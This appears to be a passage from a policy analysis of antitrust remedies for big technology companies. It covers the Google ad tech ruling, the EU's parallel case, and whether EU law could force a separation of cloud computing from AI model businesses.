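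Brinkema rejected all the structural proposals on 2 September 2026 and accepted most of the conduct rules. The court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed" and worried that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she also found a breakup too complex, noted that the government had no committed buyer, and accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestitures for unlawful tying.

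The technical objection has some merit, since an expert estimated that publishing DFP's auction code would take 24 months, twice as long as the government proposed. Yet Google's own engineers had studied similar changes, so separation was conceivable. The lack of a buyer is a weaker objection. Interested companies testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal for any large purchase. A court can also order a sale and appoint a trustee to find a buyer, or order a spin-off to existing shareholders, as happened with Standard Oil and AT&T.

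Timing was another concern. At closing arguments, Brinkema said conduct rules could operate during an appeal but a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*. This is a strong practical reason to prefer conduct rules where publishers need relief quickly, but it is less useful for judging which remedy would work better over ten years.

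The hardest part of the ruling to assess is whether the judge was right to trust Google to comply. The government had evidence that Google had replaced one criticised practice with another and had broken remedies abroad. The judge replied that the case for a breakup reflected "an unrealistic desire for certainty" and a lack of trust that Google would obey her (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*). She had a point, because this was the first US order on these practices and Google had not yet broken it.

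The conduct rules go well beyond banning the old practices. Under the main rules listed by the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. Google's tool for advertisers may not favour Google's own exchange when it bids. An outside monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, and the court can extend the term. But Brinkema rejected most of the proposed protections against retaliation and left DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, outside the data-sharing and access rules.

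The parties had until 2 October to submit a draft final judgment, and it is unclear whether the judge has since entered one. The Justice Department did not rule out appealing the refusal to order a breakup. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers in related litigation urged a New York judge not to pause their trial because of Google's own appeal.

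A third attempt to break up a large technology company ended before any judge considered a remedy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a court found that the agency had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this case and the two Google cases as three defeats out of three for the US agencies. The Meta defeat is evidence of how difficult it is to prove a monopoly, but not of whether a sale would have worked.

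### The European case on the same conduct

The European Commission reached a different preliminary view on Google's advertising business. On 5 September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion under Article 102 for favouring AdX over rival exchanges. It gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest, and said that only selling part of the business appeared likely to end them. According to PPC Land, the Commission relied heavily on Google's record of changing its practices while preserving their effects.

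In November 2025 Google offered conduct changes instead. Another PPC Land (2026) report describes them as close to the rules that Brinkema later imposed. The Commission sought comments from the industry on the offer. In January 2026 Google asked the General Court to annul the decision. The campaign group Check My Ads expected no imminent decision on remedies, according to *Check My Ads Reports Behavioral Remedies in Google Ad Tech Antitrust Case* (2026), published that October. By early December there was no public record of a forced sale.

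The US ruling does not bind the Commission, but it probably makes a forced sale harder to defend. The EU's general antitrust rules, which govern this case, still treat structural remedies as a last resort, as the 2020 DMA proposal did. Google can now point to detailed conduct rules that a US court considered sufficient. If those rules visibly fail in the next year or two, their failure will help the Commission argue for a sale.

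The Commission has more experience with sales that companies accept. In 2008, for example, the German energy company E.ON agreed to sell its high-voltage electricity network to settle an antitrust investigation, just as AT&T had agreed to its breakup. Imposing a sale under the DMA against a company's will would be much harder.

### Tests for choosing a remedy

The US cases suggest five tests for a forced sale. All five can be relevant to whether a remedy is proportionate, though none is a separate legal condition under the DMA.

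| Test | In the US cases | Under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | *Microsoft* requires clearer proof for a breakup than for a violation | The Commission must show how the sale would secure compliance, but need not prove that the infringements created the company's market power |
| Separable business | AT&T's local companies could stand alone; judges doubted that Chrome or AdX could easily do so | Affects whether a sale would work and how heavily it would burden the company |
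| Credible buyer | Its absence counted against the sale of AdX | Matters for a sale, but not for a spin-off to shareholders |
| Time to carry out | AT&T took two years after agreeing; Brinkema feared that AI would overtake a long breakup | Affects whether the remedy would be effective in time |
| Cost of supervision | Both Google judges accepted six years of oversight | Helps to show whether conduct rules would be equally effective |

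The Commission does not have to meet the *Microsoft* standard or answer the argument about tying, because both belong only to US law. A gatekeeper could still use the same facts to argue that a sale was disproportionate. For instance, evidence that a cloud company won its customers through better technology would not defeat an Article 18 case, but it could weaken the claim that selling the business was necessary to stop later infringements.

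The Commission also starts from a stronger procedural position than US agencies, which must persuade a judge to order a breakup. Under the DMA, the Commission makes that decision itself, and the EU courts review it afterwards. The courts usually allow the Commission some discretion on complex economic questions, but they would examine a first forced sale closely.

The burden of supervision is a weaker argument for a sale under the DMA than it was in the United States. The Commission already has to monitor a gatekeeper's compliance with the Act indefinitely, so another conduct rule might add little to its work. The Commission would need to show that supervision had failed, not just that it was expensive. The three earlier decisions would help if they concerned the same conflict of interest, particularly if the company had responded to each order by finding another way to exploit it. Brinkema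 had no comparable record of the company breaching her orders. Three unrelated infringements that the company corrected promptly would give the Commission the legal power to act but only a weak case for a sale.

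## Deciding where to divide a company that owns cloud services and AI models

A company that rents computing power to AI developers and also sells models that compete with theirs has the conflict of interest most likely to justify a forced sale in AI.

### Who owns which layer

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the supply of AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In the paper's example, ChatGPT is an application that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The model ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

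Google, Microsoft and Amazon each operate in all four layers. The table follows the description by Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designs its own AI chips | Designs some of its own | Designs its own |
| Share of cloud revenue | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Own models | Gemini | Several | Nova |
| Applications | Search, Maps, Drive | Office, Outlook, GitHub | Online store, smart home devices |
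| Stakes in outside developers | Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic |

All three still depend on other companies for advanced chips. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) estimates that Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing each hold roughly 80–95% of the market. Breaking up a cloud company would not remove that bottleneck.

Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers often come with cloud contracts. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

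### How common ownership could harm rival developers

When chips are scarce, a cloud company that also develops AI models could serve its own models first or charge rival developers more. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) quotes a warning from FTC staff that companies selling both computing and generative AI might discriminate in this way. It also reports that some start-ups chose Oracle's cloud because Oracle did not compete with them. Their choice shows that developers feared discrimination, but it does not show that discrimination had happened.

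A cloud company also has a strong reason to serve its rivals, because they are large customers. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that the quickest profits in AI come from growing demand for cloud services. If so, refusing to supply a rival is worthwhile only if the company expects to gain more from its own models than it loses in cloud revenue.

Bundling costs the cloud company less. It can include its own model in a package with storage and security, or count spending on that model towards a volume discount. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to other developers' models alongside Amazon's own.

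Investments can tie an AI developer to one cloud. Cloud companies have offered AI laboratories cheap computing in deals that also include equity, sometimes before the laboratory has launched a product. In 2023, Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. But such ties can loosen without a regulator's order. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.

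### Proposals to separate cloud computing from AI

Several proposals would draw the main line between cloud computing and AI models, but they rely on different legal powers.

Narechania and Sitaraman would use regulation to separate the cloud from the layers above it. Their model is the US Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they held a stake. They argue that such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because a regulator can see whether a cloud company owns a model business but must audit prices and service to detect discrimination. They recognise that an independent cloud company could still overcharge some customers or turn them away, so they would combine separation with equal-access rules.

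Ramzanali wants Congress to require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses. He would include the computing infrastructure and the tools for building software on it in the divested businesses, but leave out AI models, applications and finished software services.

Von Thun and Hanley would use existing antitrust law, including Article 102 in the EU, to force the sale of cloud businesses after a proven abuse. Under the DMA, they instead want the Commission to designate the dominant clouds, add AI models to the list of core platform services and update the duties. The Commission cannot add a new kind of service on its own, because Article 19 only lets it propose such a change to the Parliament and the Council.

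The AI Now Institute also supports separating AI models from cloud services, but does not tie the idea to a particular statute. It would separate cloud services from chip design as well, so that customers are not locked into one company's hardware. Narechania and Sitaraman are more cautious and accept that regulators might keep chips and cloud together if that improves the service.

Article 18 would be a narrower tool than any of these. A law passed by Congress could apply to every large cloud company at once, whereas the Commission would have to establish infringements by each one. However, it would not have to prove dominance, which Article 102 requires.

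Von Thun and Hanley also suggest separating AI models from operating systems. This may fit Article 18 better in the near term, because Google's Android is already a designated service and AWS and Azure are not. In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, Manganelli (2026) argues that the DMA is designed for platforms that sit between two groups of users, and so fits cloud computing poorly. He favours neutrality rules for cloud companies.

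### The attempt to make Google sell its AI investments

The closest real attempt to divide such a company concerned Google's stakes in other companies, not its cloud business or its own models. In November 2024, as part of the search case, the US Justice Department and a group of states asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments and to bar it from investing in any company that controlled "a search access point or an AI product". Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) explains the concern that AI companies might enter the search market and that Google could use its stakes in them to protect its monopoly.

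Google replied that the proposal would discourage investment in AI, and later raised national security concerns. In February 2025 an AI company that Google had invested in told the court that a forced sale would depress the company's market value and make it harder to develop new products. Jody Godoy of Reuters identified the company as Anthropic and reported its warning that OpenAI and Microsoft would benefit.

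The enforcers dropped the request on 7 March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's AI deals. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites evidence that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Mintz also links the change to the new administration's more permissive approach to AI.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but its argument was plausible. If Google had sold its existing shares, Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already paid, but the sale could have lowered the share price in Anthropic's next funding round. The ban would also have removed Google as a future investor. The judge never ruled on the request, so the case set no precedent against such sales.

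### A worked example under Article 18

Suppose the Commission has designated a company's cloud service and its AI assistant. The company also develops its own models and owns a minority stake in an outside developer. The Commission then adopts three non-compliance decisions:

- under Article 6(2), because the company used AI developers' confidential cloud data to improve its competing models;
- under Article 5(8), because it made customers subscribe to its assistant in order to use its cloud;
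- under Article 6(6), because it put technical obstacles in the way of cloud users who wanted to switch to other companies' models.

The example leaves out hoarding scarce chips because no current duty clearly forbids it. Article 6(12) requires fair conditions of access, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission could extend that duty to cloud services under Article 12 after a market investigation. Until it does, a company could reserve its best chips for its own models without adding to its infringements.

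| Remedy | Infringements cured | Possible buyers | Who pays for computing | Under Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the cloud business | All three | Existing shareholders, through a spin-off | The cloud company builds the data centres; the model business rents them | Allowed, but hardest to justify |
| Sell the models and assistant | All three, if the seller cannot re-enter | AI developers, investors or existing shareholders | The new owner | Allowed, and perhaps less burdensome |
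| Sell the stake in the outside developer | None | Investment funds or other companies | The developer, from revenue and new investors | Hard to justify on these facts |
| Functional separation | Misuse of data; the others in part | None needed | The group, with the model business charged the same prices as rivals | Easiest to justify |

Selling the cloud business would remove its reason to favour the company's models. But few companies could afford a leading cloud business, and those that could might own a competing one. Ramzanali's proposed cap of 25% on foreign ownership of US cloud companies would also rule out a European buyer. A spin-off would avoid both problems.

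The Commission would also have to decide how much of the business the order should cover. An order covering only European data centres would be easier to defend on jurisdictional grounds, but the new company might still depend on the seller for software and security updates. A worldwide order would produce a more viable business but would be much harder to defend in court.

Selling the model business could remedy the same infringements while leaving the cloud business intact. Under the proportionality test, this would count against selling the cloud business if losing the model business would harm the company less. But a model business is hard to transfer. Much of its value lies in researchers who can resign, and the seller's other products may rely on its models. The seller could also build new models, so the Commission would have to bar it from the model market for some years and enforce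 the ban.

Selling the outside stake would not address any of the three infringements, because all of them favour the company's own products. A sale would make sense if the company had used its cloud to favour the developer it had invested in.

Functional separation would restrict the model business's access to cloud customers' data. Separate accounts would also let the Commission compare what the model business paid for computing with what outside developers paid. But the same owner would still decide how much to invest and profit from favouring its own models.

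British telecoms offer a useful precedent. In 2006 BT created Openreach, a functionally separate division that gave rivals access to its local network on equal terms. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions, and in 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company within the group.

In this example, the Commission would probably have to choose functional separation. A sale would be much easier to defend if the company had already broken an order to keep customer data away from its model business.

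### Economic and political objections

The most serious economic objection concerns funding. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each planned capital spending of well over $100 billion for 2026. An independent model developer would struggle to match that. A cloud company would find it easier, since AWS alone earned 66% of Amazon's profits, according to Ramzanali. The loss of funding would therefore mainly affect the model business, which would need outside investors.

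Ramzanali adds that spin-offs might raise shareholder value, because investors could buy shares in a cloud business without buying the rest of the group. This argument would be more persuasive if the companies' shareholders were pressing for spin-offs.

A sale could also end useful cooperation between the engineers who design chips, data centres and models. Keeping chip design with the cloud business would preserve some of that cooperation, and contracts could preserve more. Nvidia and TSMC, for example, develop advanced chips together as separate companies.

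Another objection is that independent developers are already succeeding. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google's most advanced models, although no cloud company owns either of them. But both have relied on cloud companies for money as well as computing. By 2024, according to von Thun and Hanley, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had together invested $6 billion in Anthropic. Their success shows that cloud companies will supply rivals in which they hold a stake, but it is weaker evidence about how they would treat a developer with no such investor. Anthropic also has more bargaining power than a developer tied to one cloud company, because it can make several compete for its business.

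Markets may also change before a legal case ends. The Commission's case on Google's shopping service took seven years, and the appeals lasted until September 2024. In AI, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the American leaders by matching or beating their models with far fewer resources.

This objection is much stronger for models than for cloud services. In early 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 32%, 23% and 10% of the cloud market, according to the AI Now Institute. Ramzanali's later figures are 29%, 20% and 13%, so the three companies' combined share fell only from 65% to 62% during the AI boom. A cloud remedy is therefore less likely than a model remedy to be out of date when it takes effect.

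Breaking up an American cloud company would provoke the United States far more than a fine would, and the US might retaliate. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that treated foreign rules on American technology companies as possible grounds for tariffs. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among the possible targets.

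The threat does not change the legal test, but it could affect whether the Commission acts, since Article 18 makes action optional. Pressure has not stopped enforcement so far. The Commission fined Google in July 2026. A spin-off to existing shareholders would be easier to defend politically than a sale to a European company, and functional separation would leave ownership unchanged.

### Whether a breakup would make AI safer

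Some safety researchers worry that more competition would encourage developers to neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

More rivals can also make cooperation harder. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examine how EU competition law could restrict agreements between AI developers meant to improve safety, and argue that careful design can reduce the conflict. A breakup could make more such agreements subject to that law, because coordination inside one company would become contracts between separate ones.

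Separating a cloud business from a model business does not create another model developer, so it would add to the race between developers only indirectly, by making it easier for new ones to obtain computing. The AI Now Institute argues that common ownership also causes racing, because cloud companies rush out AI products to keep their lead. Separation would remove that motive, but an independent model company without cloud profits might be under even more pressure to release products quickly.

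Narechania and Sitaraman emphasise the danger that concentrated power could give a few companies great influence over public information and politics, and that the failure of one supplier could disrupt much of the economy. Ramzanali gives a small example from October 2025, when an AWS outage took down WhatsApp, Signal and other services and left some people unable to reach their bank accounts. Selling AWS would reduce Amazon's overall power, but just as many services would depend on AWS under its new owner.

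Separation could also clarify who is responsible for a model's safety, as the AI Now Institute argues. Yet some safety work, such as protecting a model from theft or detecting dangerous uses of it, requires both businesses. They would have to divide those tasks by contract, as independent developers and their cloud suppliers already do.

Safety alone could not justify a breakup under Article 18, but if a sale would disrupt important security work, the company could argue on that basis that the remedy was disproportionate.
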